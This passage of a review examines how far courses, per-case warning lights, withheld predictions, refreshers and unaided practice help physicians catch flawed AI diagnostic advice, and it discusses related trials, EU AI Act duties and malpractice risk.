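After adjustment, physicians who could see the flawed advice scored 14.0 points lower (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their scores also varied more from case to case (standard deviation 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), which would make sense if they handled some of the flawed cases well and others very badly.

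Three of the flawed group's six cases contained errors. If those errors did no harm in the other three cases, the overall loss of 14 points means an average loss of about 28 points in the cases with errors. The loss was presumably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice, since some never opened it. However, a physician who caught one error may have become suspicious of correct advice in a later case. Part of the 14-point loss could then reflect under-reliance on correct advice, and the overall averages do not show how much.

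Physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave one point for each plausible diagnosis and each correct finding, and up to one point for each next step. The most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned nine. If a perfect answer contains one finding for and one against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis is worth 18 of 30 points, or 60%.

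The original plan, filed in April 2025 as *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), gave the best final diagnosis only two points, and each finding and each next step could also earn two. On the same assumption about findings, the final diagnosis would have made up about 9% of the score. The heavier weight used instead makes the main result depend much more on whether physicians accepted a wrong diagnosis and less on the quality of their reasoning. The weighting does not create the effect, though. On the final diagnosis alone, the group with flawed advice scored 76.1% and the other group 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

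The trial gives good evidence that physicians can take a substantial course on LLMs, including instruction in evaluating their output, and still do much worse when some of the advice is wrong. Unlike in many experiments, participants did not have to read the AI's answer. This is a serious problem for any hospital that plans to treat completing a course as proof that its physicians can catch errors.

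But the trial cannot show whether the course helped. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points under the same conditions, the course prevented almost half of the loss. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference. If they would have lost only eight, it made physicians easier to mislead, perhaps by making them more comfortable with the tool. The result fits all three possibilities equally well, so it is not evidence that training fails.

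### Would any wrong information have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who proposed the performance-based framework for relying on AI, object to calling this result automation bias. They argue that wrong information from any source can lower physicians' accuracy, including a misleading textbook, a colleague's mistaken opinion or a laboratory report with another patient's results. The Lahore researchers had no group that received the same errors attributed to another source, so they could not show that physicians deferred to the advice because it came from a machine.

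The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports the objection, because wrong advice misled physicians whether the label attributed it to an AI system or to a radiologist. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a paper on how organizations approve the use of AI, adds that the experiment does not establish an effect specific to AI in every setting or show that clinicians abandoned a correct judgment they had already formed. The second limitation applies to the Lahore trial too, because its registered outcomes do not include a diagnosis from before the physicians saw the advice.

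The term also needs care because the comparison group in Lahore received good advice rather than none. Suppose physicians score 90% on a case with correct advice, 65% with none and 60% with wrong advice. The gap between correct and wrong advice is 30 points, but only five of those points are harm done by the wrong advice. The other 25 are help the physicians did not get. A group working without AI would have separated the harm from the missing help, as the hidden suggestions did in Cusacovich and colleagues' consultations.

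The objection is therefore right about the label, and it weakens the claim that physicians stopped thinking because a computer had answered. But the danger remains, because the patient is no better off if the physician would have believed the same mistake from a colleague, and physicians now ask LLMs questions far more often than they could consult a specialist. The course had also covered critical evaluation of AI output, so it is fair to ask why physicians accepted errors that the researchers thought physicians could identify.

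The right training depends on why physicians accept wrong advice. If they trust machines more than other sources, training should try to correct that belief. If they accept plausible information from any source, they need practice in comparing claims with the patient's record, and lessons about AI may do little. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving trained physicians the same errors attributed to "an AI system", "a specialist" or "a reference book", and including a group that receives no advice.

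### What courses have changed so far

A course can easily make learners feel more capable. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* (2026) describes a three-hour workshop that researchers at National Taiwan University Hospital taught to fifth-year students, who were in their first year of formal clinical training. They taught it between April 2024 and May 2025 to groups of 11 to 13. Six modules covered AI in clinical decisions, reasoning and cognitive bias, prompt writing, checking evidence, patient-centered decisions and planning for future use. In the evidence module, students compared ChatGPT's answers with those of UpToDate and DynaMed, two clinical reference works.

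Of the 150 eligible students, 139 rated themselves immediately before and after the workshop on their knowledge of AI, their use of it, their ability to evaluate it and their awareness of its ethics. Ratings rose in all four areas by 0.69 to 0.93 standard deviations, a fairly large change. In interviews and written reflections, some students also described a shift toward checking AI output, but the researchers did not test whether students checked it more often or caught more errors. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers taught the workshop themselves. Almost every student had used generative AI before, so the workshop may have improved their skills or only given them new words to describe them. The researchers call for performance tests and longer follow-up.

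A longer study has the same measurement weakness. In *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, Xin and colleagues surveyed 372 senior medical students three times over a year of hospital rotations. Senior clinicians supervised the students as they used AI tools for reading images and for decisions based on electronic records. Students who took part more in AI-assisted diagnosis later reported higher AI literacy and better critical thinking, even after accounting for earlier scores. AI literacy statistically explained 38% of the link between taking part and critical thinking.

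The survey by Xin and colleagues is some evidence against the fear that using AI inevitably erodes students' reasoning. However, the students rated themselves and were not randomly assigned to use AI more or less. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that conscientious or able students may both use the tools more and think more critically. The survey also measured participation in AI-assisted work, not in a course on questioning AI.

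*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this survey with Teng and colleagues' trial, in which misleading explanations sharply lowered students' accuracy. The paper suggests that supervision might explain the difference, since Xin's students worked with experienced clinicians and Teng's worked alone. It also points to the difference between working through real cases and answering test questions. Both explanations are plausible, but the studies may not conflict. The survey measured students' opinions of their own thinking over a year, while the trial measured students' answers after they had read false arguments, so a student could report steady improvement in the survey and still do badly in the trial.

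Test scores are more objective evidence than ratings, but higher scores may come from the AI rather than the course. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues gave 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries a 90-minute online course. It covered privacy, ethics and the use of AI in diagnosis, treatment and triage, and it taught physicians to examine AI answers and the reasons behind them before accepting them. Average scores on multiple-choice questions about clinical cases rose from 56.9% before the course to 77.6% after it, and the share of physicians who passed rose from 6.4% to 58.6%.

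The physicians took the first test without AI and the second with GPT-4. Someone who skipped the course but had GPT-4 for the second test might have improved just as much. The researchers swapped two sets of questions between groups in case one was easier, but this doesn't separate the effect of the course from the effect of GPT-4. They considered an untrained control group impractical because the course was the main reason to take part. Only about a fifth of the eligible physicians who signed up completed the study, and they were probably more interested in AI than most.

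After the course, the physicians were more confident in AI's accuracy and more willing to use it. But the researchers did not plant errors in GPT-4's answers, so the scores do not show whether the physicians became better at recognizing wrong ones.

### Studies closer to the decision itself

Hayden and colleagues came closer to measuring advice-taking. They gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then a diagnostic case with a built-in chatbot. The students ranked possible diagnoses, used the chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

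Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy did not. They seem to have noticed the AI's influence, but their ratings gave little sign that they knew whether it had helped. In courses that ask learners to reflect on how AI affected their thinking, a student can therefore correctly report that the AI changed their mind without knowing whether the change was for the better.

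Twenty-six students got worse despite the lecture, but the exercise does not show what effect the lecture had. All the students attended it, and some might have changed their rankings simply because they thought about the case twice. The researchers see the lecture, practice with AI and a teacher-led discussion as parts of one approach, which they have tested only in a pilot without an untrained comparison group.

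In a Japanese experiment published in 2024 as *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu gave 20 physicians the written histories of 20 patients and an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each. Patients used the AI system on a tablet in the waiting room, answering about 20 questions about their symptoms. The correct diagnosis was on the list in half of the cases. Ten physicians had to judge whether it was there, while the other ten only gave their own diagnoses.

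The physicians who made this judgment diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance in such a small experiment, but there was no sign of the hoped-for improvement. Asking physicians to judge the list did not give them the knowledge to do it well. They judged it correctly only 61.5% of the time, when guessing would have been right about half the time.

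Physicians who judged the list correctly diagnosed 54.5% of those cases correctly, compared with about 21% when they misjudged it, a figure calculated from the published percentages. Knowing the diagnosis may have helped them judge the list, since a physician who recognizes appendicitis can easily see whether it is listed. This is at least as likely as the explanation that judging the AI better led to better diagnoses. The researchers tested an older system in 2023, with physicians from a single department, so the experiment is mainly useful as a warning that a prompt to judge AI advice needs to come with some means of judging it, such as a fact to check or the tool's record in similar cases.

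None of these studies establishes whether a course can improve discrimination. The best evidence that training can change how people respond to an automated system's failures still comes from the Berlin experiments with engineering students.

### Warnings at the moment of use

Physicians may forget a course by the time they need it, so some researchers have tried showing the lesson on screen beside the advice. The simplest version is a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey from Saudi Arabia, describes a randomized trial in which Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students feedback that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong did not meaningfully change the students' diagnoses. The students already gave the feedback less weight than people in experiments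 usually give to advice, so Kıyak and colleagues propose that further warnings have little effect once trust has fallen below a certain level.

A more specific warning can work on people with less reason to be skeptical. In the experiment *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students, with an average age of 18.5, pretended to be clinicians and classified tissue samples for an invented disease. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time and gave a third no information. Warning students about the risk of error reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. The task needed no medical knowledge, and students could check the AI's answer by looking at which color of cell was more common in the sample. Physicians often have no such simple check when they read a plausible argument about a difficult patient.

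The third Lahore trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), combined a general reminder with a warning about each case. All 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. When physicians in one group opened a recommendation, they first saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests and, below that, a percentage and a colored light for that case.

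The percentage was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different families. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85% and the three models rated its recommendation 90%, 80% and 70%, the average would be 80% and the light would be red. Even a green light came with a standard caution, so that physicians would not treat it as a guarantee.

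Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 points higher on average than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The graders did not know who had seen the signals. The true gain could be small or large, but this is the best evidence so far that something other than a better AI can improve how trained physicians use its advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain in those cases would be about 15 points, roughly half the loss implied by the previous Lahore trial. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians.

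The source of the gain is unclear from the overall score. Red lights may have helped physicians reject wrong advice, and green or orange ones may have encouraged them to accept right advice. The lights may also have prevented many errors while causing some physicians to doubt correct recommendations. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the reminder and the lights, because every physician in one group received both. Kıyak and colleagues' result makes it reasonable to suspect that the lights contributed more than the general reminder, but nobody has tested this.

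The lights encourage physicians to think harder, but they also give them a second opinion from three other AI systems. A physician who follows a red light may have checked the patient's findings carefully, or may simply have shifted trust from one AI system to three others. Either would raise the score when the light is right.

The lights' accuracy in practice is less certain. The researchers had added errors to ChatGPT's recommendations, and other LLMs may find such errors unusually easy to spot because no model made them naturally. When an LLM makes a mistake on its own, models trained on similar text may share it, and the light could wrongly be green. The approach needs testing on mistakes that AI systems really make, with results reported separately for right and wrong advice.

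### Hiding the advice instead

If an AI system could detect its own bad advice, withholding that advice might be safest. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 259 clinicians, about three-quarters of them physicians, from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians read cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous inability to breathe properly. The cause could be any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

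Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with AI predictions. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see all the predictions or to have some withheld. Where a prediction was withheld, clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you." The researchers chose which predictions to withhold using the patients' known diagnoses, not the model's uncertainty. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. In real use, no one would know in advance which predictions were wrong, so this was close to a best case for withholding.

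| Decisions about conditions the AI got wrong | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment decision was right** | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| **Gave treatment for a condition the patient did not have** | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| **Failed to treat a condition the patient had** | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points, and hiding them recovered only five of those points. The seven-point shortfall could be due to chance. Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw those predictions, and significantly more often than without AI. In respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

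The clinicians should have known that a missing prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Before seeing any predictions, they had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. The conditions the AI did mention may also have come to mind more easily. Either would be a form of omission error, as when mammogram readers overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked. The clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld a prediction.

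Clinicians who have used similar tools may be less misled when an AI withholds a prediction. Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision support tool in practice, withholding predictions raised the rate of missed treatments by only two points compared with no AI, and accuracy returned to its original level. Among the 181 who had not, missed treatments rose by 13 points. The researchers did not test these differences statistically, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be men and physicians. But the pattern gives some support to their suggestion that formal training could teach clinicians to keep considering a condition when the AI does not flag it.

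### What prompts can do that training cannot

Physicians can learn from a course that LLMs sometimes invent test results, but not whether an LLM has invented one for their current patient. A warning system can flag errors in the specific case if it is good enough. This is a strong reason to try case-specific warnings, especially for physicians working outside their specialty, who may know how to question advice in general but lack the knowledge to find the mistake.

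Training works even when no warning appears. A physician may use a tool that has no warning lights, or receive a confident answer that every model gets wrong. Warnings can make such errors harder to catch if physicians learn to relax whenever the light is not red. The withheld predictions show that the screen can mislead physicians even when it contains no wrong advice, so training has to cover what it means when a tool shows a warning, shows none, or withholds a prediction.

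The Lahore and US results do not show which approach works better. All the Lahore physicians had taken a course, so the 7.6 points are the gain from adding warnings to training. The US clinicians received only a short introduction to the tool, and their task, patients and measure of success were different. Researchers could compare the approaches by randomly assigning physicians to a course, to warnings, to both or to neither, and testing everyone on right and wrong advice. In some cases, the warning should be missing or wrong. If trained physicians did better than untrained ones in those cases, the course would have a benefit that warnings alone do not provide.

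## What a training programme should contain

Apparently nobody has tested a complete programme for teaching physicians to question AI advice, so a medical school or hospital has to assemble one from parts, some better supported than others. In the table, "experiment" means trials with clinicians, "analogy" means evidence from other people or other industries, and "expert opinion" means recommendations that nobody has tested.

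| Element | When | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **How AI advice fails in general** | Medical school, or a first course for practising physicians | Expert opinion |
| **Facts about the particular tool** | Before first use | Expert opinion, and a weak analogy with online workers who learned where a simulated AI failed |
| **Supervised practice on cases, some with planted errors** | First weeks of use | Analogy with the Berlin engineering students |
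| **Assessment before independent use** | After supervised practice | Experiment for the need (the Lahore trials), expert opinion for the form |
| **Refreshers** | At set intervals, and after a change in the model or the patients | Analogy with aviation |
| **Regular practice without AI** | Throughout training and practice | Analogy with aviation, and one observational study of endoscopists |

### General knowledge, and the medicine behind it

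The first course can be short. Learners need to know that AI advice can leave out something important as well as be wrong, that rejecting good advice also harms patients, and that a confident tone is little evidence that advice is right. *Bridging the gap between AI and traditional teaching methods in medical education* recommends that students classify a tool before using it, as a generative model, a predictive algorithm or a clinically validated system, and use this to decide how much to trust and supervise it. The categories overlap, since a hospital can validate a generative model too, but asking what kind of tool it is takes little effort. The article also proposes exercises such as testing a dermatology model on patients from different racial and ethnic groups.

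Learners need medical knowledge to judge an AI's answer, and a lecture on AI cannot supply it. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, gave 148 final-year students at Imperial College London ten exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Five of the answers were wrong. On the median question, 61% of students judged the answer correctly, and this fell to 56% when the researchers excluded those who gave vague or inaccurate reasons.

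When the published results are averaged across questions, students recognized about 71% of the wrong answers but only about 57% of the right ones, so they were more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. They knew they were checking an AI, which may have made them suspicious, and fewer of them responded as the questions went on. Still, this class probably didn't need more warnings about AI errors.

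The researchers then asked which earlier teaching had helped. Of the comments on the school's official teaching, 72% named the pathology module or interactive sessions in which students worked through cases by answering questions. Only 5% of students were familiar with "clinical prompt engineering", the skill of wording requests to an LLM for clinical purposes. The answers about teaching were the students' own opinions, only 57% of students answered the question, and the researchers did not compare students who had studied more pathology with those who had studied less. But the answers make sense, because most of the accurate reasons students gave for their judgments involved a specific pathology test, and a student has to understand a test to notice that an LLM has misread it. This favors putting AI advice into ordinary case teaching over running a separate AI course.

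AI exercises can begin before students know much medicine, if the aim is modest. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* describes an exercise for the first month of medical school, before students are taught about genetic diseases. They criticize ten ChatGPT answers that the instructors already know, compare their criticisms in small groups and receive individual feedback on the references they cite. They can hardly judge the answers from their own knowledge yet, so they mainly learn to look things up. According to *How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education*, students rarely learn to check LLM answers against guidelines or original research, although many already use LLMs for study.

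### Facts about the particular tool

Before physicians use a tool, the hospital should give them a page of facts about it, including who it was tested on, which inputs it lacks, its known errors and the threshold at which it raises an alert. Similarly, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, proposed in 2026 that radiology residents learn to ask which patients, years and manufacturer's equipment a model's test data came from, and what the cancer rate was in those data. He considers it informative in itself if the model's manufacturer will not answer. Residents should also learn that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

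The threshold changes what a physician can infer from an alert and from the absence of one. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients on a ward develop sepsis, and the hospital can set its alert at either of two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients with sepsis who trigger an alert** | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| **Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert** | 190 of 950 | 57 of 950 |
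| **Chance that an alert is right** | 17% | 30% |
| **Chance of sepsis when there is no alert** | 1.3% | 2.7% |

If the hospital raises the threshold to reduce interruptions, each alert deserves more attention than before, but a patient without an alert is twice as likely to have sepsis as before. Physicians who learned to use the tool at the lower threshold will be too reassured by the absence of an alert unless someone tells them about the change. How often an alert is right also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. On a ward where only 20 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the lower threshold would produce 16 correct alerts and 196 false ones, so about 8% of alerts would be right.

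Different kinds of tool need different facts and different practice.

| | Facts to provide | Practice to emphasize |
|---|---|---|
| **Image tools** | Findings and image types that the tool often misses or wrongly marks | Searching the unmarked parts of the image |
| **Alerts and risk scores** | The threshold, the local share of alerts that are right, and inputs that are often late or missing | Checking the inputs, and considering the disease when no alert appears |
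| **LLMs** | The version, whether it searches medical sources, and how much of the patient's record it can see | Wording the request, checking facts and sources, and adding what the answer leaves out |

The page of facts about an AI tool is hardest to write when the tool is an LLM, because physicians can ask it anything and its maker may update it without warning. A hospital could instead collect a few dozen questions that its own physicians often ask, have specialists agree on the answers, test the LLM on those questions, and repeat the test after each update.

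### Supervised practice and permission to work alone

Learners should experience AI failures for themselves during practice, since warnings alone did little for the Berlin students. A teacher can start with prepared cases that mix good and flawed advice, then move to real patients using a method such as DEFT-AI.

*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) provides a small example with a single tool. Eight radiology residents saw examples of the tool's output, then scored lung damage on 150 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19. They read 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with AI always visible. When AI was optional, they asked for it in 70% of cases, mostly for mild and moderate damage. AI reduced their scoring errors and raised their agreement with one another by 22%. The researchers also report that the residents resisted the tool's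 larger errors, defined as those beyond a margin that five experienced radiologists had agreed to accept. All the residents saw the examples first, so the study cannot show whether seeing them helped. It also did not follow the residents over time, so it cannot settle whether AI makes trainees more or less skilled.

Learners should practise different things at different stages of their careers. Students mainly need to connect AI advice with the diseases they are studying. Residents make real decisions and are still forming habits, so they need a supervisor who sometimes asks what they thought before they consulted the AI. Specialists who reject most correct suggestions, as the dermatologists did, need more cases in which the AI was right and they were wrong. Specialists also need practice with questions outside their own field, where they are closer to beginners.

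Finishing the course should not be enough to let a physician work alone, since the trained physicians in Lahore still did much worse when some of the advice was wrong. But no study has established a pass mark for a test, and a short test is too imprecise to certify one person. Programmes can sensibly use the first test to decide who continues under supervision, then add further cases over the following months to make the estimate of each physician's performance more reliable.

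### Refreshers and the aviation model

Airlines faced the same problem decades before hospitals did. Automation made flying safer but left some pilots less able to fly by hand and less attentive to their instruments, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by eye specialists and Lufthansa flight-safety staff. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 set the automatic throttle incorrectly, relied on it to maintain their speed and crashed in San Francisco.

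Pilots practise regularly in simulators throughout their careers. EU rules require 48 hours every three years, though requirements vary between jurisdictions. The physicians in Lahore, by contrast, took a single course. Ong and colleagues propose simulations in which the AI fails, each followed by a structured discussion of when the clinicians trusted it and why.

The comparison with aviation has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. Aircraft of one type behave alike, while patients differ and can refuse a plan. Aviation also has stronger central oversight than healthcare. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system above a stated maximum crosswind. An LLM has no such stated limit and may not signal when a question is beyond its ability, so a simulation can rehearse only a sample of its possible failures. Airline safety has also improved for many reasons, and its safety record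 does not show how much simulators contributed.

The pilot's fallback is also not easily transferred to medicine. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing must reduce it step by step and, if necessary, fly by hand, which every airline pilot can do. A family physician who turns off the AI while choosing a treatment for a rare cancer may have no better basis for the decision, and needs a specialist instead.

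The idea that competence expires does transfer to medicine, where it can expire overnight when a software update changes the tool. Programmes should therefore hold refreshers after such changes as well as at regular intervals. A new model, a new threshold, new scanning equipment or a new group of patients would each justify a short session on what has changed, with a few cases that the tool now handles differently.

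Physicians can help to find those cases. Pesapane would have residents write one line whenever they overrule the model or drop their own judgement to follow it, which after a year would show where the model fails in their department. Each case would need follow-up to establish which was right. The record would also miss every error that the physician and the AI share, so a hospital should review a sample of cases in which the two agreed. Ong and colleagues suggest monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI, but a rising rate would be ambiguous, as it was among the radiologists who came to accept more flags.

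### Practice without AI

Physicians who always work with AI may lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. The main evidence is an observational study, cited by Ong and colleagues, of endoscopists who regularly used AI during colonoscopy. When they worked without it, their rate of finding adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using AI. If AI use caused the drop, that is a serious loss for patients, but an observational study cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or the workload. The study also measured a visual skill, so it is weak evidence on whether LLMs weaken diagnostic reasoning.

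For trainees, the greater risk is never developing clinical skills in the first place, which Ong and colleagues call "never-skilling". They suggest restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. A complete ban would be hard to enforce, since students already use LLMs informally, and would delay the practice they need in judging AI advice. Reserving some cases and examinations for unaided work seems more workable.

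For qualified physicians, Ong and colleagues propose a minimum amount of unaided practice and "surprise breaks" from AI. Both would also give hospitals the baseline they need to detect a loss of skill. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests its image graders regularly, but few physicians face such tests after passing their specialty examinations.

Unaided practice can harm patients if it deprives them of a useful tool. If endoscopists who gained as much from AI as those in the colonoscopy trial (about 14 percentage points) turned it off for one procedure in ten, they would miss adenomas in about 14 more patients per 1,000 than if they always used it. Practising on recorded videos and stored scans avoids this. So does reading a patient's X-ray before opening the AI result, which gives the physician practice and the patient the benefit of both readings. Pesapane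 recommends reading first as protection against adopting the AI's answer, but given the results of his experiment, preserving skill is the better reason to do it. Nobody knows how much unaided practice is enough.

### What official bodies require or recommend

The European Union's AI Act originally required organizations to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this duty. Organizations that supply or use AI must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of what their staff already know and whom the systems will affect. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the law's publication to 24 July and its entry into force to 27 July. A hospital could probably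 comply with much less than the programme described here.

The Act sets stricter duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which will include many AI medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations using these systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. The July amendments left this wording unchanged, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to provide high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

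For medical devices, these duties now start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias. The weak effect of warnings in the Berlin experiments supports this argument.

The US Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline physicians. Ashoo quotes its April 2024 policy, which makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. The Federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to interpret the output and justify their decisions. In December 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability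 for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reported new recommendations on tools that deliver care themselves, such as by diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. The recommendations will take effect only where state boards adopt them.

Education bodies have mostly published lists of what to learn. The International AI in Medicine Education Working Group's *Global Framework for an AI Curriculum in Medicine* (2025) has seven parts and 24 objectives for clinicians and trainees at every level. Its most relevant material is the case studies in which AI and clinicians disagree. Other objectives concern leadership, costs and future technologies such as quantum computing, so a school could cover much of the list without ever asking students to decide whether to accept a particular piece of AI advice. The Association of American Medical Colleges' (AAMC) *AI Competencies Across the Learning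 Continuum* sets out national competencies for US medical schools, and the American Medical Association (AMA) offers practising physicians case-based courses on evaluating and overseeing AI. These are expert recommendations, and they do not specify how well a physician must perform.

### What can undo the training

Physicians need time to use what they have learned. If questioning a piece of AI advice takes five to ten minutes, doing so once for each of 20 patients would take 100 to 200 minutes a day. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of GPT-5 and two older models in which evidence supported only 60% to 65% of the models' medical assessments, so a physician who checked everything would have a lot to look up. A programme therefore has to teach which advice deserves the full routine, and the hospital has to leave time for it in the schedule. If managers count on AI to let each physician see more patients,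 physicians will lose the time for checking first.

Supervisors may know less about AI than their residents. *Perceptions, Usage, and Educational Impact of ChatGPT Among Medical Students in Germany* names educators' limited digital skills as a possible barrier to AI teaching and points to a 22-item questionnaire for assessing those skills. Supervisors usually know more medicine, which makes this gap less damaging. A supervisor who has never used an LLM can still ask where a test result appears in the record or which diagnosis is missing, but may not realize that the model repeated the resident's guess or that the tool never received the patient's medication list. Supervisors should take the course and the test before their residents do. An experienced resident could demonstrate the tool while the supervisor leads the clinical discussion.

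Malpractice law may give physicians a reason to defer to AI even after they have been trained to question it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented mock jurors with two malpractice cases, one in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and one in which a radiologist had missed a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Jurors sided with the plaintiff less often when the AI had also missed the problem.

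The AI was right in both cases. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false flag seldom harms anyone and is seldom sued, so the legal risk lies mainly in dismissing flags that turn out to be right. Accepting every flag and ordering another scan therefore looks safer for the physician, even when the scan is likely to do the patient more harm than good. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine. Physicians who have learned to recognize false flags may accept them anyway.

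These cases were simulated, and there are few real precedents. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, and the same team found that double-checking AI results could reduce the risk of liability. If a hospital measures its tool's errors for training, the figures might also help in court. A brief note explaining why the physician disagreed would show that they had considered the flag. The AMA wants further measures, including laws that shield clinicians when AI products harm patients and require companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance.
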